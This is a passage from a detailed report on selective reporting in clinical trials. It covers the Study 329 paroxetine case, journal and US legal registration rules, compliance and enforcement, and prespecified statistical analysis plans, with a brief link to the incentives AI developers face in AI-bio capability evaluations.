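# Trial registration and prespecified analysis plans as checks on selective reporting, and their use for AI-bio evaluations

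## What selective reporting is and how a plan fixed in advance counters it

Selective reporting means publishing some of a study's results and leaving out others, depending on how they came out. It matters most in clinical trials, because doctors, guideline writers and regulators rely on published trials to judge whether a treatment works and what harm it does. Even if every figure in a selectively reported paper is correct, the choice of figures gives a distorted account of the study, and someone who has only the paper cannot see what was left out. The main remedy is for researchers to state in a dated public record, before any results exist, what they will measure and how they will analyse it.

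### The parts of a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to get the treatment or to join a control group, which gets a placebo (a dummy pill), an older treatment or ordinary care. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them at the end is evidence that the treatment had an effect. In a blinded trial, the participants, and usually the staff who assess them, do not know who is in which group. Unblinding is when the analysts learn the group assignments, after which they can see which way of handling the data favours the treatment.

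An outcome is anything the researchers measure to compare the groups, such as deaths, blood pressure or a score on a questionnaire. They name one primary outcome, or a few, to judge the trial by, and use it to calculate how many participants they need. The others are secondary outcomes. For each outcome, statisticians usually calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a single test of a drug that does nothing has a one in twenty chance of a false positive.

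Sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) record the plan in three places. The protocol sets out the study's purpose, design, outcomes and conduct. The statistical analysis plan (SAP) specifies in more detail how the statisticians will treat the data, including which patients they will count, how they will handle missing values and which test they will run. The statisticians are meant to finish the SAP before unblinding. The registry is a public, time-stamped database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, in which the sponsor enters the design and outcomes. Leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005. Plans can change for good reasons during a trial, and the proper way to change them is through an amendment, a dated record of the change.

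### The arithmetic of choosing afterwards

Suppose a treatment does nothing and a trial measures k independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05). The probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for 5 outcomes, 46% for 12 and 64% for 20. These figures count differences in either direction. A sponsor can usually use only differences that favour its drug, and the chances of at least one of those are 12%, 26% and 40%. A team that measures 20 outcomes and then writes its paper around the best result therefore has a 40% chance of reporting a positive finding for a useless drug.

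Real outcomes are seldom independent. A patient whose mood lifts, for example, will tend to score better on every depression scale. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 5%, and most trials fall between that and the figure for independent outcomes. If twenty overlapping scales behave like five independent ones, the chance is 23% instead of 64%. Correlation does not change the average number of false positives, which is 0.05 times the number of outcomes, so false positives occur in fewer trials but more of them occur together. Three or four related measures that are all statistically significant can therefore seem to confirm one another when they reflect the same chance result. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides 0.05 by the number of outcomes tested and works whatever the correlation.

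One named outcome can be defined and tested in many ways, so counting named outcomes understates how much freedom investigators have. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, describes a 2018 case study that reanalysed one trial under eight definitions of a bleeding outcome. The odds ratio (the odds of bleeding with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so that 1 means no effect) ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Nobody showed that the original investigators had picked their definition to suit the data, but a plan that promised only to measure "bleeding" would have let them choose any of the eight.

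### Study 329

The best-documented case of selective reporting is a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at twelve North American centres between 1994 and 1997. The participants took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks.

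The protocol had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the average change in total score. The other was the share of "responders", patients whose score ended at 8 or below or fell by at least half. There were also six secondary outcomes. The company had specified that a difference of 4 points on the scale would be large enough to matter clinically.

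The blind was broken in October 1997. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, and 66.7% of the paroxetine group had responded, compared with 55.2% of the placebo group. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference on any secondary outcome. Yet Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001), in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

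They reached that conclusion using four measures that were not in the protocol. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) compared the two lists in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, using internal documents that GSK had to hand over in a lawsuit. The p-values are for paroxetine compared with placebo.

| Outcome | Place in the protocol | p |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D total score | Primary | 0.13 |
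| Responders (HAM-D of 8 or less, or halved) | Primary | 0.11 |
| Depression subscale of a structured interview (K-SADS-L) | Secondary | 0.07 |
| Mean score for clinician's overall impression (CGI) | Secondary | 0.09 |
| Autonomous functioning | Secondary | 0.15 |
| Self-perception | Secondary | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact | Secondary | 0.46 |
| Relapse in the follow-on phase | Secondary | 0.24 |
| HAM-D of 8 or less | None | 0.02 |
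| HAM-D depressed mood item | None | 0.001 |
| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | None | 0.05 |
| CGI of "much" or "very much" improved | None | 0.02 |

The measure "HAM-D of 8 or less" did the most to make paroxetine look effective. It is the responder definition without its second half, which also counted patients whose scores had halved. Removing that half changed the status of only eleven patients, three on paroxetine and eight on placebo, but it moved the p-value from 0.11 to 0.02. In early drafts the authors called the shorter measure "remission". A reviewer at the journal JAMA, which rejected the paper in 1999, pointed out that remission and response overlapped. The authors then dropped the word but kept the numbers, in the place where a reader would look for the response rate. In the published text they listed response, "i.e., primary outcome measure", among the results that favoured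 paroxetine, although their results table gives its p-value as 0.11.

The date when the four measures entered the analysis is partly disputed. Company documents mention remission in April 1997, before the unblinding. For the K-SADS-L mood item, Jureidini and colleagues found no mention until at least eight months after it. Keller and his co-authors described their depression measures as declared in advance, and the company's report attributed the additions to an "analysis plan" drawn up about two months before unblinding. Nobody outside the company has seen that plan. A later team repeatedly asked GSK for it and did not receive it, so the timing, on which the defence depends, rests on the sponsor's word.

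Jureidini and colleagues counted at least 19 analysed outcomes beyond the protocol's eight, and 4 of the 27 were positive. With 27 independent outcomes and a useless drug, the formula above gives a 75% chance of at least one false positive and an average of 1.35 false positives. Four is more than that, but all four measure depressed mood or overall improvement in the same patients, and two come from the same scale, so they cannot count as four separate findings. The results on both primary outcomes favoured paroxetine and would be compatible with a small benefit, but they do not support one as large as the company had said would matter.

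Keller and his co-authors replied to critics in 2003 that they believed the drug worked and that the HAM-D result was a false negative because the scale was the wrong instrument. GSK maintained that the article reflected the investigators' honest views. The investigators may well have been sincere, but they would have taken a positive HAM-D result as proof of efficacy, and a negative result alone doesn't make a scale unsuitable. A defender of the paper pointed out that the full figures were in the results table, but most readers of a trial report rely on the abstract.

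In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) independently reanalysed the data, following the original protocol and leaving out the four added measures. They found no statistically or clinically significant benefit on any prespecified outcome; across the three groups the p-value was 0.20 for the change in HAM-D score and 0.27 for response. Their efficacy figures agreed with those in the company's internal report. The two teams reached opposite conclusions because they treated different outcomes as decisive, not because anyone had altered the efficacy data.

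For harms, by contrast, the classification of events had changed the counts. Keller and colleagues reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 5 of 93 patients on paroxetine and 1 of 87 on placebo, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". The company's internal report had 7 and 1, and Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 and 2. Several of the reanalysts had criticised the paper beforehand, and they acknowledged that a few of their codings were open to argument, but they published their working notes. Even the company's own count for paroxetine was higher than the one in the journal.

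In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, and allegations that it had helped to prepare and publish a misleading article. The journal first attached a warning, an "expression of concern", to the Study 329 paper in September 2025. Other papers had cited it 451 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026, a judge dismissed a suit to force a retraction. The journal's review was still open the following week, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026).

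### Four forms, and what each document can do about them

The crudest form of selective reporting is hiding a whole trial. The paroxetine trials include examples of this too, or at least of long delay. *Paroxetine treatment in children and adolescents with major depressive disorder* (2006) reports a trial that ran from 2000 to 2001 but reached a journal only in June 2006. Jureidini and colleagues found that the letters GSK sent to doctors who asked about the drug in 2000 and 2001 left out other pediatric trials with negative results. Registration counters this because, if sponsors must register a trial before it starts, outsiders can see that it exists and ask where its results are. An SAP doesn't help, because outsiders won't look for the analysis plan of a trial they don't know about.

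Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than the prespecified ones, or changing their rank or timing, without saying so. Registration also addresses this if someone compares the published paper with the entry, as the COMPare project at Oxford did for leading journals. The comparison is less useful when the entry is vague. "Improvement in depression", for example, would have covered eight of the twelve rows of the table above, including all four of the added measures. Prieto and colleagues list what a full definition needs: the variable and how it is measured, the time point, the form of the result (such as a change from baseline or a final value), and the way of summarising it across patients (such as a mean or a proportion of responders). Much of this detail belongs in the SAP. They also caution that a mismatch between plan and paper does not prove bias, since investigators may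 have changed course for a sound reason before they knew the results.

Choosing among analyses is harder to spot, because the outcome stays the same while the method changes. Under the protocol for Study 329, analysts were to test all three groups together first, and to compare paroxetine with placebo only if that overall test was significant. It was not significant, but the company's report and the published paper gave only the pairwise comparisons. Statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is necessary, which is a good reason to settle the question before the data arrive. Registry entries rarely include this kind of detail, so it has to go in the SAP. The SAP guards against selective analysis only if the trial team finishes it before unblinding and an outsider can check the date. Outsiders cannot check the date of Study 329's "analysis plan" because they have not seen it.

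Authors can also report the results but describe them in the conclusion as better than they are. Brown University, the lead author's employer, issued a press release (2001) headlined "Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds". A month later GSK told its sales representatives that the trial had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". Registry entries and analysis plans can't prevent such claims, but a reader can check them against a public primary outcome in a few minutes, and an SAP that states beforehand what result will count as success leaves less room for argument about what the numbers mean.

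AI-bio evaluations, which test how far an AI model could help someone make or use a biological weapon, are subject to similar pressures. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the model's developer says stronger safeguards are required. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the scores. A result above the threshold can delay a release or make it more expensive, so the developer, like a drug company, has a motive to reconsider the standard after seeing the scores.

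## Registering a trial and posting its results

When SmithKline Beecham began Study 329 in 1994, ClinicalTrials.gov did not exist, and the company had no duty to tell the public what it planned to measure. Leading medical journals now refuse to publish a trial unless its investigators registered it in advance, and US law requires the sponsors of most drug and device trials to register them and later post the results. The journals' rule came first and covers more kinds of research, but it does not require sponsors to post results.

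### The journal editors' rule

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors whose recommendations many other journals follow. In 2004, all 11 of its member journals simultaneously published an editorial announcing that they would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry at or before the start of enrolment. The editors described a problem of "selective awareness", in which doctors and researchers knew about some trials but not others. Registration was largely voluntary, and registries held only a small proportion of trials and differed in what they recorded and how much the public could see.

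The threat works because it applies before the first patient enrols, when the sponsor does not know how the trial will turn out and wants the option of publishing a good result. To keep that option, it has to register, and the entry stays public even if the result later gives the sponsor a reason not to publish. The threat would have little effect on a sponsor that had already seen a disappointing result, because that sponsor would lose little by not publishing in a journal.

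The rule took effect for trials starting on or after 1 July 2005. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration* sets out a transition period for older trials. The journals would still accept papers on trials registered late, but from 13 September 2005 only if the authors had registered the trial before submitting the paper.

The current policy, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, is stricter and more detailed. Investigators must register a trial by the time the first patient consents to take part. ICMJE goes by the date they first submitted the entry, since a registry may take some time to post it. The policy defines a trial as any project that assigns people to an intervention to study its effect on health. Interventions include drugs, devices, surgery, behavioural treatments, diets and educational programmes, and early safety studies are not exempt.

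The registry must be free to search, open to anyone who wants to register, run by a non-profit body and able to check that its entries are valid. ClinicalTrials.gov qualifies, as do the primary registries in the World Health Organization's network. Each entry must contain a minimum set of 24 items. The committee regards an entry as inadequate if any item is missing or uninformative, or if the entry is sealed from public view. Approval by an ethics committee does not replace registration.

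ICMJE says registration is meant to prevent selective publication and selective reporting, avoid duplicated research, help patients find trials they might join, and show ethics committees what similar work is under way. It adds that registering a trial only when submitting the manuscript meets none of these purposes. By then the researchers know the results and can write the entry to fit them.

The ICMJE policy is a recommendation, and each journal enforces it for itself. Editors may make exceptions, although ICMJE wants these to be rare and expects authors to explain in the paper when they registered and why they were late. Editors may also consider whether the failure to register was likely to have led to biased reporting. If the results in a registry differ from those in the article, ICMJE makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining the discrepancy. The check that journals apply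 most consistently is therefore whether a trial has a registration number, regardless of what the entry contains.

### Which trials US law covers

Congress made registration a legal requirement in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set the detailed requirements in a regulation known as the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017. The rule governs only what sponsors must submit to ClinicalTrials.gov, and HHS (2016) stressed in its introduction that it imposes no requirements on how they design or conduct trials or on what data they collect. A sponsor can therefore comply fully even if its trial is poorly designed, provided that it describes the trial accurately.

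The text in force is in the eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), part of the US government's online code of regulations. A drug trial is covered if it meets four conditions:

- the researchers assign the treatment, as opposed to observing what patients already take;
- it is not a phase 1 trial, the small early kind that mainly tests safety and dose;
- it studies a drug or biological product that the FDA regulates;
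- it has a link to the United States, through a site there, a product made there and exported for the study, or an FDA permit to test a new drug in people.

Device trials have similar conditions, with an exemption for small feasibility studies. A trial with no control group also counts, since the rule treats any trial with prespecified outcomes as controlled. The law does not cover trials of psychotherapy, diet or surgical technique unless they also involve a regulated product. It also does not cover foreign trials with no American link.

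The duty falls on the "responsible party", which is the sponsor unless the sponsor hands the role to a principal investigator who controls the data and has the right to publish. The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days after the first participant enrols. A person counts as enrolled once they consent to take part. The entry contains about forty items, including the design, the planned number of participants, the expected completion dates and every primary and secondary outcome. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, then has 30 days to post it. If the trial tests a device that is not yet on the market, NIH withholds the entry until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the sponsor asks for earlier posting.

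A sponsor can therefore meet the legal deadline but register too late for the journals. In a long, blinded trial the three weeks hardly matter, because nobody has results to react to yet. They matter more in a short, unblinded trial, where the first patients may have reached the primary outcome by day 21.

### When results are due and what they must contain

The law goes further than the journals by requiring results even if nobody writes a paper. The sponsor must submit them within one year of the primary completion date, the day the researchers collected the last data for the primary outcome. The same deadline applies to a trial that stopped early. If a secondary outcome takes longer to measure, its results are due within a year of its last measurement.

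A manufacturer can postpone the deadline by certifying that it is seeking, or may later seek, FDA approval for the drug or device, or that it has applied or will apply within a year for approval of a new use. Results are then due 30 days after the FDA grants approval, or after the manufacturer withdraws its application and does not resubmit within 210 days. For a new use, a letter of refusal from the FDA also starts the 30 days. The delay can last at most two years from the certification. Since a manufacturer may certify on the last day of the first year, a trial can lawfully go three years after primary completion without posted results.

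NIH can also grant extensions for good cause, and a sponsor may ask for more than one. In extraordinary circumstances, the department can waive parts of the requirement if the sponsor explains why a waiver is consistent with public health or in the interest of national security. The department must then tell Congress why within 30 days.

For each primary and secondary outcome, the sponsor must post a table of results by treatment group. Each outcome is labelled as primary, secondary, "other pre-specified" or post hoc. The sponsor must also report any statistical analysis that was specified in the protocol or SAP and carried out, and any analysis it has already made public, so a company that announces a favourable p-value in a press release must add that analysis to the registry.

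If these rules had applied to Study 329, the company would have had to post the results for all eight protocol outcomes, none of which was statistically significant. It would also have had to label the four measures that made paroxetine look effective as either prespecified or post hoc. The post hoc label would have undercut the paper's conclusion, and a false or misleading claim to the government that the measures were prespecified could have led to penalties.

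The tables have gaps. The rule requires results for planned analyses that the team performed, so a skipped analysis leaves no blank cell. In Study 329, for example, a reader would have had to check the protocol to notice that the overall test was missing. For harms, sponsors must list every serious adverse event, every other event that affected more than 5% of any group, and deaths from any cause. But the rule prescribes no vocabulary, so they choose the term for each event. A sponsor might still list suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability".

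### The protocol and analysis plan arrive with the results

The law also requires sponsors to publish the full protocol and the SAP, which they upload when they submit results rather than at registration (section 11.48(a)(5) of the rule). Results are due within a year of the primary completion date, when the last primary data are collected, or within three years with a certified delay. The requirement to publish the two documents applies to trials with a primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017.

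The upload must include amendments that an ethics board has approved and that apply at all trial sites. Each document has its date on the cover page. The sponsor may black out personal details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information before submitting.

While a trial is running, outsiders normally have only the registry entry, with its short description of each outcome. The detailed plan, which specifies things like how the analysis handles patients who drop out, becomes public when the sponsor already knows the results. The upload date shows that the document existed by that day, but for any earlier date readers have to rely on the cover page, which the sponsor wrote. In the paroxetine case, the company would have had to hand over the "analysis plan" that it said predated the unblinding, assuming that plan was its SAP. Critics could then have read it, but they would still have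 had only the company's word for its date.

The rule sets only a latest date for publishing both documents, so a sponsor can publish them earlier. A sponsor that wants to prove its plan predates unblinding can deposit it beforehand somewhere with an independent time stamp.

The two sets of rules compare as follows.

| | Journal policy (ICMJE) | US law (FDAAA and Final Rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Any that assigns people to a health-related intervention | Trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices with a US link, except phase 1 and device feasibility studies |
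| Register by | First patient's consent | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Results in the registry | Not required by the journals | Within a year of primary completion, or up to two years after a certified delay |
| Protocol and SAP | Authors state whether they will share them | Public with the results |
| Penalty | Refusal to publish | Fines, loss of federal grants, court action |

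### A vague entry and a precise one

Until the results are available, the registry entry is the only public commitment, so it matters a great deal how precisely the entry defines the primary outcome. The Final Rule requires the name of the measure, a description of the metric and the time point. It does not separately require the method for combining patients' results into one figure for each group, which Prieto and colleagues recommend as the fourth element of the definition.

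The entries below are invented for illustration. Both could describe the primary outcome of the same eight-week trial of a drug for depression.

| Element | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Depression | Total score on the 17-item Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), as rated by a clinician |
| Time point | End of treatment | Eight weeks after random assignment |
| Metric | Improvement | Change in each patient's score since the start of the trial |
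| Aggregation | Not stated | Average change in each group |

Suppose this trial's investigators use the same three instruments as Study 329: the HAM-D, a structured interview and a clinician's overall impression. Under the vague entry, they could choose any of the three as their measure of depression. "End of treatment" could mean week eight or each patient's last visit before dropping out. They could report improvement as an average change or as the share of patients who improved by some set amount. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible primary outcomes, even before anyone varies the set amount, whereas the precise entry allows only one. For a useless drug, the chance of at least one false positive among the twelve would be below the 46% for independent outcomes, because these overlap heavily, but well above the 5% that a reader of the published paper would assume.

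An entry can meet all three of the rule's requirements and still leave room for selective reporting. "Response on the HAM-D at week eight" has a measure, a metric and a time point, but it would have fitted both the protocol's definition of response in Study 329 and the shortened version that made paroxetine look effective. The entry also has to give the cut-off for response.

Even the precise entry leaves some choices open, such as the statistical test and the treatment of missing scores, which belong in the SAP. Registry staff review entries and can notify the sponsor of apparent errors, deficiencies or inconsistencies, which the sponsor has 15 days to correct or address. Passing this review is no defence if the FDA later takes action. ICMJE gives editors grounds to reject an entry with uninformative fields, which seems to include the vague entry above.

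### The archive of earlier versions

Sponsors can edit their entries, and they must update most items at least every 12 months. They must also report a change in recruitment status within 30 days and check the whole entry again when they submit results. The rule requires NIH to keep every earlier version public, so readers can still check what the sponsor first submitted.

Suppose the sponsor of the invented depression trial registers it in March 2023 with the average change in HAM-D score as the primary outcome, and the researchers collect the last primary data in June 2024. In September 2024 the sponsor edits the entry to make the share of responders the primary outcome and the average change a secondary one. The current page now looks consistent with a paper that reports responders. But the archive also holds the March 2023 version, and a reader who compares the two can see that the sponsor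 switched outcomes three months after the last primary measurement.

Such a comparison takes a few minutes and needs no cooperation from the sponsor. Critics of Study 329 could check its protocol against the paper only because a lawsuit forced the company to release its files.

However, the archive records when the sponsor told the registry about a change, which may be long after the decision. The 30-day deadline for protocol amendments applies only if the investigators have to inform participants of the change, and they would seldom have to do so for a new way of summarising a depression score. A team that switched outcomes for a good reason in January, with the trial still blinded, could lawfully wait until December to update the entry. If the last patient finished in the meantime, an honest amendment would look the same in the archive as an opportunistic one. The team's dated amendment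 would show when it made the decision, but the public sees that document only when the protocol is posted with the results.

The date of the last measurement is also only a rough guide to when the sponsor learned the results. In an unblinded trial, the investigators may have a fair idea of the outcome long before the final patient finishes. In a blinded trial, the statisticians may not see the group assignments until weeks after the final patient finishes. The archive doesn't help when a sponsor registers late, because the first version may already reflect what the sponsor knows.

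### How many trials comply

In the most recent official count, published in an April news release, the FDA reported that 29.6% of studies highly likely to fall under the reporting requirement, and past their deadline, had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov (FDA, 2026). The figure comes from an internal analysis. On 30 March, the agency had messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 registered trials that appeared to lack results or might not have cleared the registry's quality review.

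The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency did not disclose what period the 29.6% covers. The period matters because a trial whose results fell due last month has had less time to report than one whose results fell due in 2019. The figure also counts only trials with no results at all. The other 70.4% includes trials that reported late, so fewer than 70.4% reported on time.

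An independent count from two years earlier gave a similar result. Researchers at Oxford run the FDAAA Trials Tracker, a website that uses registry data to list overdue trials. According to the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the tracker showed in February 2024 that 16,135 of 20,855 covered trials (77.4%) had reported results, leaving 4,720 that had not. The FDA's share of missing results is higher, but the two counts use different methods, so the difference is not evidence that compliance got worse between 2024 and 2026.

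The reasons so many results are missing are disputed. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said in the release that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavourable results and keeping them secret from patients and scientists. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise sponsors, accepted in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) that this may happen in a limited number of cases, but said that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist.

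We cannot tell from the 29.6% figure which explanation is right, since nobody outside the sponsor knows what the unposted results contain. The published evidence makes treatments look better than they are if negative trials go missing more often than positive ones. If trials go missing at random, the evidence is smaller and less certain but not biased. The lawyers represent sponsors, who have reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but Makary offered no breakdown by result. Each explanation could well be true of some sponsors.

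Unregistered trials are much harder to count than missing results. The FDA can find overdue results by searching the registry for entries past their deadline, but an unregistered trial has no entry. The 29.6% figure also leaves out these trials, because the agency worked from studies in the registry. Late registration is easier to spot, because a reader can compare the trial's start date with the date its entry was first submitted.

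Early enforcement reflects this. Between 2013 and April 2021 the FDA sent 58 preliminary warnings, 57 about missing results and one about missing registration information, according to RAPS, the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff. That ratio is not evidence that nearly everyone registers.

### Warnings and fines

When a sponsor appears not to have complied, the FDA first sends a pre-notice that describes the possible violation and gives the sponsor 30 days to correct it. Agency staff then check the registry again. If they conclude that there is still a violation, the FDA issues and publishes a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which starts a second 30-day period, as RAPS explained when the agency finalised its guidance on penalties. After that, the FDA "generally intends to seek" a fine, taking the circumstances into account.

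In a presentation for sponsors, the FDA put the penalty at up to $10,000 a day until the sponsor corrects the violation, which comes to as much as $3.65 million for a year's delay. If the federal health department funded the trial, it can also withhold the rest of the grant and any future grants. Injunctions and criminal prosecution are possible too.

The agency rarely gets past the first stage. As of 24 April 2026, Wicks and Clissold had counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists the formal notices, and the column for the amount of any fine is empty for all eight. The recipients were five companies, a foundation and two doctors, and none is among the largest drugmakers.

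The first notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, almost four years after the company completed the trial in June 2017. The FDA had sent a pre-notice nine months earlier, in July 2020, which the company ignored. The table records a response letter in December 2021. Five of the other seven rows also show one, between three and a half and ten months after the notice.

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, or UAEM (2023), petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly, publish its enforcement priorities and set up a public dashboard of pre-notices. The FDA replied a year later. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it agreed to make the pre-notices public but denied the request to fine those who do not comply, citing its discretion.

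There is a reasonable case for that position. Even UAEM's *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* reports that the 57 pre-notices counted for 2013 to 2021 led to compliance in more than 90% of cases. If a letter is usually enough, a fine adds expense and litigation for little gain, and the law is meant to get results published, not to punish anyone.

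The weakness is that the FDA sends so few letters. In *Open Up Your Eyes*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory put the number of pre-notices at 39 for 2023, fewer than one for every hundred of the 4,720 trials that the Oxford tracker listed as unreported early the next year. A sponsor with an awkward result also knows that it can wait for the letter without risking a fine, because it will have two warnings and two 30-day periods before the FDA seeks any money. More than 90% of sponsors that received a warning complied, but that does little to deter the others from missing the deadline.

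The March 2026 messages reached far more sponsors than the pre-notices had, but they rank one step below pre-notices in the enforcement process. They asked sponsors to comply voluntarily before the agency considers whether to take further action. Wicks and Clissold took them as a hint of firmer enforcement, at least in its early stages.

Some enforcement against individual companies has followed. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported in November that the FDA had written to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October for failing to report trial results. The FDA had earlier written to Duchesnay about "potential noncompliance" over a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy.

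## Writing the statistical analysis plan and closing it before unblinding

A sponsor can register a trial on time, define its primary outcome precisely and post the results within a year, and still have dozens of analyses to choose from when the data arrive. The registry entry for the invented depression trial was precise, but it left the statistical analysis plan (SAP) to specify which patients to count, how to handle missing scores, which model to fit and how often to look at the data before the trial ended.

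The standard guidance is E9, which regulators and drug companies agreed on through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), a body that aligns drug rules across Europe, Japan and the United States. FDA published the American edition, *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in 1998. It is not binding, and sponsors may take another approach that satisfies the law.

### Two p-values from one trial

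Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo, and the primary outcome is recovery at week eight. In the placebo group, 30 patients recover and 8 drop out, meaning they stop treatment and miss the week-eight assessment. In the drug group, 43 recover and 14 drop out. The statisticians can count the dropouts as failures or exclude them from the analysis.

The usual test divides the difference between the two recovery rates by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance if the drug did nothing:

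z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates in the treated and control groups, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients, and p is the recovery rate in the two groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

| | Drop-outs count as failures | Drop-outs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30/100 = 30.0% | 30/92 = 32.6% |
| Treated group | 43/100 = 43.0% | 43/86 = 50.0% |
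| Difference | 13.0 points | 17.4 points |
| Both groups together | 73/200 = 36.5% | 73/178 = 41.0% |
| Standard error | 6.8 points | 7.4 points |
| z | 1.91 | 2.36 |
| p-value | 0.056 | 0.018 |

The same patient records give a result that misses statistical significance in the first column and reaches it comfortably in the second. Leaving out the drop-outs raises the recovery rate by 7 points in the treated group and by less than 3 in the control group, because more treated patients dropped out. If some treated patients left because the drug made them ill or did not help, the second column excludes patients for whom the drug failed.

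Counting drop-outs as failures may also be wrong, since some of them may have recovered at home. If all 8 control drop-outs recovered and none of the 14 treated ones did, there would be 38 recoveries in the control group and 43 in the treated group, with a p-value of 0.47. If instead all the treated drop-outs recovered and none of the control ones did, there would be 30 and 57, with a p-value of 0.0001. The 22 drop-outs are 11% of the trial, and assumptions about them can determine whether the treatment appears to work.

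One sentence in the SAP would have removed the choice:

> The primary analysis will include every randomised patient in the group to which they were assigned. Patients who, for any reason, stop the assigned treatment or have no week-eight assessment will be counted as not recovered.

The p-value is then 0.056, and the sponsor has to report a trial that narrowly missed significance. It can still publish the other column, labelled as a secondary analysis. A second sentence should name the test, because the choice of test also changes the p-value. The continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, would raise 0.056 to 0.078. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the drug's favour, would halve it to 0.028. E9 also halves the significance level for one-sided tests, to 0.025, so the trial would still miss significance.

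### Deciding which effect the trial should estimate

The two columns also answer different questions, and ICH addressed this problem in an addendum that it adopted in November 2019 and that appeared in the United States as FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Its central term is the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate. An estimand has five attributes:

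- the treatments that the trial compares;
- the population of patients that the question concerns;
- the variable, or outcome, that the researchers obtain for each patient;
- the way of handling any intercurrent events that the first three attributes do not already cover;
- the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference between two percentages.

An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and changes what a patient's measurement means, or prevents it from existing. Common examples are stopping the drug, adding another drug and dying. ICH describes five strategies for handling such events. The table applies each strategy to a patient in the invented trial who stops the drug in week three.

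| Strategy | What the analysis uses for this patient |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The week-eight result, whatever the patient took after week three |
| Hypothetical | An estimate of the week-eight result if the patient had not stopped |
| Composite variable | Failure, because stopping is part of the definition of failure |
| While on treatment | The patient's condition up to week three |
| Principal stratum | Nothing, if the question concerns only patients who would be able to stay on the drug |

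Counting drop-outs as failures is the composite strategy. Leaving them out resembles the principal stratum strategy, but the remaining groups are no longer alike on average, so the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. The 86 treated patients who remain could stay on the drug, whereas the 92 control patients who remain could stay on a placebo, and some of them would have stopped taking the drug if they had been given it. A real principal stratum analysis would have to estimate which control patients would have tolerated the drug, which requires assumptions that nobody can check directly.

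ICH also separates stopping treatment from leaving the study, which older trials often grouped together as "drop-outs". A patient who stops the drug but attends the week-eight visit still has a usable result, and the estimand determines whether the analysis should use it. If a patient can no longer be reached, the result is missing and the statistical analysis has to deal with the gap. The distinction also affects trial design, since a treatment policy estimand is of little use if staff no longer contact patients who stop treatment. The addendum therefore has sponsors settle the estimand before the method of analysis.

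A sponsor that specifies an estimand can still choose a flattering question in advance, such as how well the drug would have worked if nobody had suffered side effects. ICH doubts that this question would interest regulators or doctors much, because being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be a bad outcome. But the sponsor has to ask it openly, and critics can object before they know the answer.

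### The other choices

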